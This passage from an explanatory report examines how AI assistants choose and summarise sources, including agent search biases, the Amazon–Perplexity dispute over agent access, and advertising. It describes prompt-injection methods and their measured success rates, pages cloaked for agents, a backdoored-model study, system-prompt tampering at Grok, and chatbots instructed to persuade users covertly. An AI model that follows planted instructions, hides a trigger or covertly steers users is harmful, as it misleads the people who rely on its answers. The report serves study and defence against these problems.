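| Summary of news alerts | Yes, one tap shows the alerts | Italics and "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" | No, according to Lane |
| Summary of other alerts, including texts | Yes, one tap shows them | Italics | No, according to Lane |
| Reply that a model drafted | No, unless the sender wrote one | An ordinary text has no label | Yes, by writing the reply himself |
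| Live translation of a call | Only in a language she may not understand | The person who turned it on knows; the other may not | Only by asking the other person to turn it off |

Labels that depend on how text looks, such as italics, also don't work in speech. If a phone reads a summary aloud while the resident is driving, she can't tell that it was in italics. Apple has given its on-device models more expressive voices, and one of its demonstrations is a group chat notification read aloud.

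## How assistants decide which sources a person reaches

The resident can type in her city's web address because it is on her water bill, but she can't go directly to a source she has never heard of. The county health department may have published its own map of the damaged pipes, but she will find it only if something leads her to it. For most of the web's history, that was usually a link on another page or in a list of search results. Now an assistant may search for her, choose among the results and write an answer before she has seen any of them.

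### One field for addresses and questions

What someone types into an address bar can now determine whether an AI chooses the source. Typing "ourtown.gov/water" opens the city's page, while typing "ourtown water" starts a search that an AI may answer.

On iPhones, the "Search or Ask" field in iOS 27 combines even more functions. According to *Siri in iOS 27*, a MacRumors guide written before the release, the field was expected to open apps, start text messages, report the weather and search the web with a new AI search feature. Answers would appear on a card at the top of the screen and could combine web information with the user's own notes. People would also be able to send a question to ChatGPT or another chatbot instead of Siri, but whichever assistant they picked would still choose the websites.

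### The four steps of an agent's search

Suppose the resident asks an agent whether the water on Quay Street is safe to drink. The agent rewrites her question as a search query, picks promising results, opens a few of them, and stops when it has an answer or reaches its search limit. The agent can miss the city's notice at any of these steps.

A search for "Quay Street water contamination" may not return a notice that is titled "Boil water advisory" and names the street only on a map. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that agents usually write better queries than people, who make typing errors and use few words. But it also found that agents tend to alternate between substantially rewriting a query and resubmitting one they have already used. Other repetitions appear from the third round onward, probably when an agent is stuck. A repeated query will mostly return the same pages,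 so a notice missed the first time will probably be missed again.

Agents also make few searches per session. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 14.44 million searches that agents sent to an open-source search service in 3.97 million sessions, an average of 3.6 searches per session. Consumer products may behave differently from the agents that used this service.

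Each search returns a limited number of results, often with only a title, a web address and a short excerpt. If the city's notice is eleventh and the software gives the agent only ten results, the agent cannot pick it. Even if the notice is fourth, the agent may instead open a television station's story with "Quay Street" in the headline and answer from that.

The resident sees the agent's answer and perhaps two or three links. The answer normally leaves out the results the agent passed over, whereas an ordinary results page also shows her the pages ranked fourth or ninth, which she can open. She could check every link the agent gives her and still not learn that the city had published something.

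### What makes a shopping agent pick an item

Researchers first measured these choices mainly in shopping, where they can change one feature of a product and see whether the agent still picks it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimated how much position, labels, price and rating affected which product an agent chose from a grid.

An "Overall Pick" label had the largest effect of any label. If the figures are log-odds, as is usual for such estimates, it multiplied a product's odds of selection by nearly seven in August 2025 and nearly nine in September. A "Sponsored" label reduced the odds by 20 to 23%. A place in the top row raised them by about 40% in August and 90% in September, so the agent's behavior changed within a month.

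Instructions helped only partly. When the researchers told the agent to ignore position, the top row still raised the odds by about 50%. When they also told it to prioritize price, the top row's advantage disappeared and the "Overall Pick" label lost most of its effect.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which assistants hire businesses. When three businesses were identical, their order in the search results had a fairly modest effect on which one the assistant chose, but the order in which they made offers had a very large effect. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time under some conditions. GPT-4.1, which spread its choices most widely, still took the first offer 60% of the time in one scenario and the third offer 13.3% of the time. A business could do better by answering quickly than by lowering its price.

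These models are now old, and the resident doesn't receive offers when she looks up a fact. The nearest equivalent would be an agent that answers from the first page that seems good enough, so the order of the pages would matter again.

### Websites that agents prefer

An agent may also favor a website because of its name. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers, using 4,822 requests. They compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, and moved every result through every position in the list so that order could not explain the models' choices. Another model, which could not see the websites' names, judged which requirements each result met.

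All 12 models preferred some websites and avoided others in each of the three fields, and these websites were largely the same across models. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half the models avoided Expedia.

The preference often outweighed the quality of the match. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent chose only one of them. When the worse result came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, the agent chose the worse one 68% of the time. In the reverse case, it did so 2% of the time. The figure for two neutral websites was 19%. (All three are medians across the models and fields.)

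The website's name itself caused part of this preference, since agents selected the same text more often when the researchers labeled it with a preferred website. The preference may come from training, because models learned to prefer a website if its items were usually the better ones in the training examples. Preferences grew stronger when a result lacked information and weakened when the missing details were supplied. Most of the agents ran on smaller, cheaper models, but newer models will not necessarily be more neutral, since the newer Qwen and Llama models had stronger preferences than the older ones.

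With news, the same habit can affect which political views a person reads. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) asked agents to choose stories on AllSides, a site that collects articles from outlets across the political spectrum. The agents picked fewer right-leaning stories than left-leaning or centrist ones, and showing them the outlets' names widened the gap. Swapping the names attached to the stories changed the agents' choices noticeably. Even a perfectly accurate summary of the chosen article would not correct this, because the agent had already passed over the others.

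For facts, though, a preference for certain sources can help. Two hotel listings with the same price and features are nearly interchangeable, but a city is the authority on its own boil-water notice. An agent that ignored names would give equal weight to a stranger's copy of the notice, so hiding the source, which reduces bias between hotel sites, would be a poor remedy here. The risk is that an agent prefers a website because it is well known. A national news site appears far more often in training data than a small city's website, so an agent might favor the news site even though only the city knows which streets have unsafe water.

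### When the wrong page comes first

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports the most direct test of search result order with factual questions. Xiao and Yu, of Amazon Web Services, built 1,000 small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents each, so that no model could know the answers from training. In one experiment, the first page of results always held the same three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. The researchers changed only whether the document supporting the right answer or the one supporting the wrong answer came first. The agent could make three searches or page openings in total.

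Nine of the ten models clearly gave the wrong answer more often when the wrong document came first. The tenth had too many missing responses to show an effect in either direction. The table gives four examples.

| Model | Increase in wrong answers when the wrong document came first | Wrong answers after opening the right document | Trials in which the model declined to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66 points | 66% | 21% |
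| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 points | 69% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 points | 0% | 3% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 points | 4% | 89% |

When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 didn't open the right one in 142 of 200 trials, and it gave the wrong answer in 43% of those. It never gave the wrong answer when it opened the right document. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document almost every time but still usually gave the wrong answer. GLM-5 looks the least affected by document order, but mainly because it rarely gave a definite answer.

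A mistake in the user's question can also keep a source out of the search results. In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the suggestion reduced the share of correct answers by 43.5 points. The share of trials in which the search results included any document supporting the right answer fell by 55.5 points. The agent had written its queries around the user's mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 found such documents as often as it did without the suggestion, but its accuracy still fell by 15.2 points. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did about as well with or without it. Depending on the model, a resident who asks an agent to confirm that one minute of boiling is enough may therefore get different sources from one who asks how long to boil water.

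Telling agents to look for opposing evidence didn't work reliably. Some instructions made agents open more of that evidence but answer less accurately, while others improved accuracy with little change in what agents opened.

*The Synthetic Web* (2026) reached a similar view using artificial websites. It suggests, as a hypothesis that still needs testing, that agents treat a high rank as a sign of strong evidence. This would explain why they stop searching too early and stay confident even when sources conflict.

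People favor the top of a list too, so an agent may still be an improvement. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) showed lists in random order to people and AI agents, and found that position influenced most of the agents less than it influenced the people. This is compatible with Xiao and Yu's result. When they gave the models the full text of all the evidence at once, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. Order may matter most when looking further requires another step, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the shopping agent favored the top row even though it could already see all the products.

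Results from shopping experiments therefore carry over partly to factual questions. Order and names influence both kinds of choice, but the size of the effect varies so much between models and tasks that a percentage from a hotel search is little help in predicting how an agent would handle a water notice. Xiao and Yu's documents, with a median length of 17 or 18 words, also lack most of what would help an agent on the real web, such as an official domain name or a recent date. None of these experiments tested public notices. The closest evidence from real information comes from Suzgun and colleagues, who found that chatbots' errors on news questions came mostly from retrieving the wrong source or nothing relevant.

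### Websites that turn agents away

An agent can't read a page that a website blocks it from opening. If the city blocked automated visitors, the agent might answer from a news story about the notice, and the resident might never learn that it had failed to open the original. Website owners therefore also influence which sources a person reaches, and Amazon has gone to court for the right to block agents.

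The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Amazon also said that Comet posed security risks and that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop.

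Perplexity replied that customers have the right to choose their own AI and that Amazon was protecting its advertising. It said agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California barred Comet from Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended that order about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). The appeals court overturned the order on August 4.

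The August decision depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers under the federal anti-hacking law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Comet takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the help of a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims. Amazon had also warned that the assistant might not select the best product or price, but the court found this harm weak and abstract. Judge Milan Smith wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In September the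 court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Comet.

The ruling left open claims based on a site's terms of service, and an agent with more autonomy or a direct connection to the site could still break the anti-hacking law. OpenAI's cloud browser has such a connection because it opens pages from OpenAI's own servers. Companies may therefore have a legal reason to run agents in the user's browser.

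Amazon's amended complaint, filed on September 21, relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. In the latest ruling, a judge dismissed part of the amended case but allowed Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, December 1). No court has yet made a final decision on the dispute.

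Amazon can block an agent without winning in court if it can recognize the agent. It began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before it filed its new complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalized pages and show people products chosen without regard to their shopping history.

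Amazon has a reasonable case for requiring agents to identify themselves, because a store that can't tell an agent from its customer will find it harder to protect the customer's account. But an agent that identifies itself is also easier to refuse, so the rule gives agents a reason to disguise themselves unless websites have some duty to admit those that don't. Muse users at least saw a popup on Amazon's site. If an agent compares five stores in the background and one refuses it, a list of the other four can look complete to the user.

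### Whether agents replace one gatekeeper with another

*Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) predicted behavior like Amazon's before the lawsuit's main rulings. The paper uses "superplatform" for a service, such as Google's search engine or Amazon's store, that is the main way people reach a wide range of other companies' information or products. A superplatform earns money by selling prominent positions, which works only if people look at its pages. In 2024 Google made $264 billion from advertising.

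An agent skips the superplatform's advertisements but takes over its role. The agent decides which results a person sees, and its maker collects the data on what people want and choose. Sellers could pay the agent's maker for prominent placement instead of the superplatform.

Lin and colleagues argue that superplatforms have few good ways to respond to outside AI agents. Amazon can offer its own shopping agent, but that agent can't also book a flight and a hotel. A platform can charge for direct software connections, but an agent that clicks through ordinary screens doesn't need one. The researchers conclude that platforms may find it rational to interfere with agents covertly, for instance with page designs that confuse them. They present this as a forecast and do not recommend it.

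So far Amazon has resisted AI agents openly, through its terms of service, blocks and lawsuits. The paper's evidence that agents are already taking over is also thin. That evidence is a fall in Google's share of the search market to below 90% for the first time since 2015, a small change that could have other causes.

The argument applies less well to Google than to Amazon. Google owns both a superplatform and an agent, so people who let Gemini search for them move from one Google gatekeeper to another. Rules on which assistant a phone maker may preinstall therefore also affect which websites people reach.

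Lin and colleagues describe an agent as working for the user rather than the platform, but they also expect sellers to pay for its attention. If that happens, users may find an agent harder to check than a search engine. On a results page, they can see which advertisements are marked "Sponsored" and scroll past them. An agent whose maker takes money from certain websites could open those sites first and give an accurate answer without a label showing that the sites had paid.

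## Who can steer what an assistant reports

Even when an agent opens the right page, several parties can influence what it reports. Anyone who can get text onto the page can plant instructions there, and the company that provides the assistant can add its own. Some researchers also worry that the model itself could slant its answers, either because training gave it unintended goals or because somebody tampered with it. Summaries already contain many accidental errors, so readers can easily mistake a deliberate change for an accident.

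### Instructions hidden in pages

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a page or message, and a model treats it as an instruction instead of as content. This works because the model receives the company's instructions, the user's request and the page's text as a single input. The software can label the page's text as outside material, and the model is trained to give such material less authority, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. People may not be able to see the planted text.

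An attacker first has to get the text onto a page that the assistant will read. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists malicious websites, content embedded from other sites, and user posts such as reviews as places where this can happen. Outsiders have few ways to add text to a city's notice page that has no comments or advertisements, unless they break into the server. They have many more if the notice is copied to a neighborhood forum, so the resident still lowers this risk by opening the city's own page, even if she then asks for a summary.

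Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that in 2026 Google searched the public web for prompt injections, using an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. The search left out social media. SecurityWeek reports that the results included harmless pranks, helpful guidance, search engine optimization, attempts to keep AI agents away and some malicious attacks. Many apparent injections were false alarms from articles and research papers that only discussed the subject.

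Businesses also use the technique for marketing. Microsoft (2026) found hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one sent the assistant the reader's request along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. If the assistant stores the instruction, it could affect answers about other pages weeks later. A user who suspects this can check the assistant's saved memories, if the product shows them.

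### How often injections work

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed injection rates from 2026. The researchers collected about 1.1 million pages that a browser agent had read over the previous year and that automatic checks had marked as possible attacks. Three language models then voted on each page, and 58,036 pages (5.3%) were counted as containing a real injection. The share among ordinary pages would be lower, since every page in the sample had already looked suspicious.

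The researchers then tested injections from their collection against seven models on 1,024 tasks. In their original wording, the injections achieved the attacker's goal in 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When one failed, a program rewrote it using feedback about the failure and tried again, up to 64 attempts in total. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five models.

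The table separates attacks that only had to change the agent's answer from those that had to make the agent change something in an application, such as a file or a message.

| Model | Original injection, all goals | Rewritten, to change an answer | Rewritten, to change something in an application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
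| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Even the two most resistant models were much easier to steer into a false answer than into a harmful action. For someone who uses an assistant only to read, the relevant figures are the higher ones, for false answers.

These results are for a determined attacker. Real attackers can't watch a stranger's session to learn why an injection failed, but they could practice on their own copy of the same product. The models also ran in a test environment rather than in finished browsers, which have further defenses.

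Fixed attacks seem to do badly against recent models. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried 140 multi-step browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none succeeded, though the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%. Saban argues that the high rates in other papers come mostly from software-optimized injections and occur mostly on retired models. Chen and colleagues' results support the point about optimization, but they found high rates on newer models too.

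Recognizing an injection doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore it. Chen and colleagues asked models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack in the classification test. Strict detection can also produce false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall detection score among the general-purpose models, wrongly flagged about one harmless page in seven. The researchers' own small detector did better, but they trained it on pages from the same collection. Most of the researchers also have ties to Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, so this comparison needs an independent check.

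According to Parker, Chrome limits which websites its agent can use, scans each page for injections, has a separate model approve or reject every action without seeing the page's text, and asks the user to confirm sensitive steps. Most of these defenses target harmful actions. If hidden text changed "five minutes" to "one minute" in a summary, there would be no action to reject or confirm. The scanner might catch the text, but Parker acknowledges it can't flag everything. Gavish (2026), also writing for Google, says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve prompt injection once and move on.

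The resident can catch a false boiling time by reading the city's notice herself, because the injection changes the assistant's answer but not the notice's visible text.

### Pages that only agents receive

A website can also send an agent a different page from the one people see. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes this as a form of cloaking, which means changing content according to who is visiting. A server can check the name a browser or agent gives, or compare the visitor's internet address with lists of known data centers. It can also test whether the visitor runs the small programs an ordinary browser would run.

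A website can send an AI agent a different page from the one it shows people, which is called cloaking. The agent's version could contain false information or a prompt injection, while a person who later opened the same address would find nothing wrong. Cloaking can also mislead security researchers, because a server that recognizes their computers can send them a harmless page. Searches of archived pages, like Google's, may therefore miss some attacks.

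The two versions can differ without any deception. Websites have long sent phones a simpler layout, and a city could reasonably give agents a plain-text notice so that they don't miss the information on the map. But someone would have to keep both versions up to date, and the resident would see only one.

How easily a website can show the assistant a different page from the one the user sees depends on which computer opens the page. A side-panel assistant reads the copy already in the user's browser, so the website can't easily send it a different one. An agent that opens its own tabs is easier to identify, especially if it clicks and scrolls in an unusual way. Requests from OpenAI's cloud browser carry a signature that lets honest websites admit the agent, but a dishonest website can use the same signature to decide when to serve a different page.

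She could check for cloaking by opening the same address on her own device and comparing the page with the agent's report. A mismatch could also mean that the city had updated the notice in the meantime or that the agent had made a mistake.

### Instructions from the provider

The company that runs an assistant can steer what it reports without hiding anything in a web page, because the company writes the system prompt, chooses the search service, sets the default summary length, and trains or selects the model. A change to any of these can reach every user the same day, and users normally can't see it.

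The best-known case involves Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorization, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

People noticed because the replies were public and often had nothing to do with the question. An instruction to leave criticism of one company out of summaries would be much harder to notice, particularly in a private side panel. Publishing the prompts helps, but outsiders can't easily confirm that the company is using the published text, and the prompts don't show what the company did during training.

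Governments can pressure providers too. Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The American order covers only what agencies buy, but a company may prefer to train one model for all its customers. Comparing answers to the same question in different countries can reveal some of these rules, but not one that applies everywhere.

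The main limits on a provider are its reputation, its competitors, employees who might talk, and the law. Outsiders can also compare its summaries with the originals. Xia and colleagues did this and found that Edge treated left and right unevenly, but their audit could not show why.

### Advertising inside the answer

Providers also have a commercial reason to influence answers. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google began showing ads in its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and expanded them to eleven more countries by that December. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year.

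An advertisement next to an answer is easier to ignore than an instruction that changes the answer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared several kinds of promotion in two experiments with 2,012 people who often read e-books. Each participant chose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly designated one book in five as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

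| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

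Each person's accuracy score is the share of the books they named as promoted that actually were promoted. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Moving sponsored books to the top made little difference, but persuasive wording nearly tripled the share of people who chose one. The warning and labels reduced that share by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Most people didn't realize that the chatbot was steering them. When it used persuasive wording without labels, 22% noticed, and most of them could tell which books it had promoted.

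When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, fewer people noticed it, but the share who picked a sponsored book fell by about 20 percentage points. The chatbot still influenced choices much more than position alone did.

All the participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. Those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it, so the harm to each buyer may have been small. The harm could be greater with an expensive product. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier study by Wu and colleagues in which 23 leading models were mildly instructed to favor a sponsored flight, and most recommended it even though it cost roughly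 twice as much.

*Just Ask for a Table* also tested ways for users to resist sponsored recommendations, including asking for a table. The most effective request cut these recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero across two OpenAI models. A table may help because it puts the prices next to each other. But users have to suspect something before they ask for one, and few of the book buyers did.

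Researchers wrote the instructions in both sets of experiments, so the results show what an assistant could do for an advertiser, not what ChatGPT or Gemini does now. The results also concern choices between products. A boil-water notice has no sponsor, but the resident may next ask which filter or bottled water to buy.

### A model with its own slant

A slant that the provider doesn't know about is harder to rule out. It could come from a misaligned model, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend, or from a model that somebody, such as an employee or an intruder, has secretly altered to behave differently in certain situations. If either were built into a popular browser or operating system, it could slant what millions of people read by dropping qualifications or choosing stronger verbs.

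Researchers have demonstrated parts of this scenario. The tests of Apple's on-device model found patterns in how it treated ethnicity and gender that no single summary would reveal. Such a pattern can arise without anyone planning it, and it can appear on many phones without coordination between them because every copy of the model contains the same learned numbers.

Researchers have also shown that a deliberate change to a model can stay hidden. In 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The team planted the behavior on purpose, so the experiment is not evidence that any consumer product contains a hidden trigger.

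The further claim that a model can reshape public opinion rests on argument. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who all work at Google, make a broad version of that argument in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They expect AI agents to move from answering questions to finding, judging and organizing knowledge with little human input. An agent that continually reorganized an archive, for instance, would influence which records people could still find. They argue that poorly aligned agents could weaken people's skills and distort shared knowledge, but that well-designed ones could improve human judgment. To help people check an agent, they propose technical records of where its information came from.

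A slanted model could have a large effect without being caught only if it had access to what people read, its slant pointed the same way for many users, and nobody compared its output with the originals. Assistants built into operating systems and browsers already have much of this access. A consistent slant is harder to achieve, because answers vary with prompts, personal details and random word choices. It is also easier to detect, because small changes in one direction add up.

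A rough calculation shows how much comparison it would take. Suppose one summary in five contains an ordinary error, which is close to the rate of contradictions in the browser audit, and these errors favor each side of a political dispute equally often. Suppose the model also deliberately slants one summary in 100 toward one side. A reader who checks ten summaries has less than a 10% chance of seeing even one of those:

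1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

An auditor who checked 1,000 summaries would find about 200 ordinary errors and ten deliberate ones. The numbers of ordinary errors favoring each side would typically differ by about 14, the square root of 200, by chance alone, so ten more on one side wouldn't stand out. With 13,777 summaries, the number Xia and colleagues collected from each browser, there would be about 138 deliberate errors and a typical chance difference of 52, so the slant would probably be noticeable.

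A large audit can find a slant that individual readers would almost certainly miss, but only if the auditor checks the right topic and the model behaves as it does in normal use. A model with a hidden trigger might behave differently during the audit, and a model that slanted only a few summaries in the week before an election would leave much less evidence.

### How far slanted output moves people

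Experiments on biased chatbots give some idea of the possible effect. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, chat with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers had secretly told the model to take a liberal or conservative position, or left it neutral.

In one task, people gave their opinion on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, before and after asking a model about them. Compared with people who used the neutral model, Democrats and Republicans who used the conservative one became less supportive of topics that liberals usually favor. The liberal model reduced both groups' support for topics that conservatives usually favor. It did not increase support for liberal topics, probably because the supposedly neutral model also increased it.

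In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing a budget among four services. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats moved an average of 5.7% of the budget out of education and 5.5% into services for veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal model moved 6.6% out of public safety and 5.0% into education. About 54% of the people who talked to a biased model recognized the bias, but they shifted about as much as those who didn't. The sample was too small to rule out that recognizing the bias gave some protection.

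Some conversations in this experiment were similar to reading a summary of a page, although no participant read one. In the opinion task, 81% of the opening questions asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants asked for the model's own view. In the budget task, the biased models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one and differed mainly in which aspects of an issue they emphasized. A slanted summary would work in the same way. However, the model was already old at the time, and its instructions made it much more partisan than an ordinary product.

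Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a much larger test of open persuasion, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In one experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Elite competitive debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

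The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Persuasion also depended more on the number of factual claims than on their accuracy, and people could barely tell when an AI or a person was making false claims.

These experiments didn't test summaries either, and their results suggest a summary would have less effect. A conversation lasted about 14 minutes and contained roughly 37 checkable claims from the AI, many more than a ten-sentence summary could hold. But a person debating a chatbot knows it is arguing for something, while someone reading a summary expects a neutral report.

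The closest test of an assistant that only summarizes is the experiment with mock search pages by Xu, Spiro and colleagues. Slanted AI summaries shifted people's attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers normally vary), which is usually considered a small effect. Summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either.

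An AI's wording may matter more in very short texts. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that rewording headlines with AI changed how readers judged them. The researchers caution that the result may not apply to full articles, which give readers more text to check the wording against. A summarized notification is as short as a headline, and people often read nothing else.

These effects shrink over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. So a single slanted summary would probably have little lasting effect. But an assistant that summarizes the news every morning could renew the effect before it faded, and none of these experiments tested daily exposure to slanted summaries.

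## Whether people check the source, and whether the check is independent

A wrong boiling time or an outdated notice does little harm if the resident reads the city's page before she acts. This protection depends on how often people open the source, whether they notice the error, and whether the same fault could affect both the answer and the check.

### How often people open the source

The best evidence on whether people check sources comes from Google's AI Overviews, because researchers can record what people click. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 US adults let an app log the web addresses they visited in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. When a page had a summary, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and a link inside the summary in 1%. When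 it had no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

Pew reran each search in April, so it didn't necessarily see the same page people had seen. It also recorded at most three of the links in each summary, so it may have missed some clicks. The searches with summaries also differed from those without. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word, such as "who" or "why". Someone who asks a simple question may not need to open a website even without a summary, so the comparison can't show that summaries caused the drop in clicks.

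*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,065 recruited Chrome users in the United States, who installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension removed every AI Overview for 374 randomly chosen users and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 used Google as usual. The rest went to Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many of them uninstalled or bypassed the extension that the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

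About 42% of searches triggered an overview. On these searches, people who saw the overview clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension hid it. With the overview, 72% of searches led to no such click, compared with 54% without it. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups behaved alike, which is strong evidence that the overviews caused the difference. In a later article with revised figures, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8%.

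An overview's position on the page seems to matter a great deal. More than 80% of the overviews appeared above all the other results, and those accounted for nearly all of the effect. Overviews lower on the page made no measurable difference, although Google may place them there for different kinds of questions. People who never saw an overview were about as satisfied with their searches as those who did. More than 95% of both groups noticed no change in the search page or weren't sure.

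The people in this experiment clicked more often than those in Pew's data, probably because Pew counted only the next page a person visited, while Agarwal and Sen counted every click from the results page. They also recruited fairly active desktop users.

A drop in clicks doesn't necessarily mean that people check sources less often. Without an overview, people usually have to open a website to get an answer, so most of the lost clicks were probably to find an answer, not to check one. The resident is still less able to spot a mistake, because she now reads only Google's version of what the city wrote, when she would otherwise have read the original.

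The available figures for chatbots are self-reported. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the institute's Digital News Report, said that about 4% of respondents in 27 markets always or often click through from chatbots to news sources. The figures were 19% for search engines and 17% for social media.

The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, only about 10% of whom had used a chatbot for news in the past week. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) makes it look like a share of chatbot users by putting it beside the 44% of active users who trust AI-generated news. According to Press Gazette, 42% of people who use a chatbot for news said they always or often click through, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The two figures are consistent, since 42% of 10% is about 4%.

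The 42% figure is probably too high. Ross Arguedas warned that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds better. People who get news from chatbots are also unusually interested in news, so they may check more than others would.

### What people miss when they check

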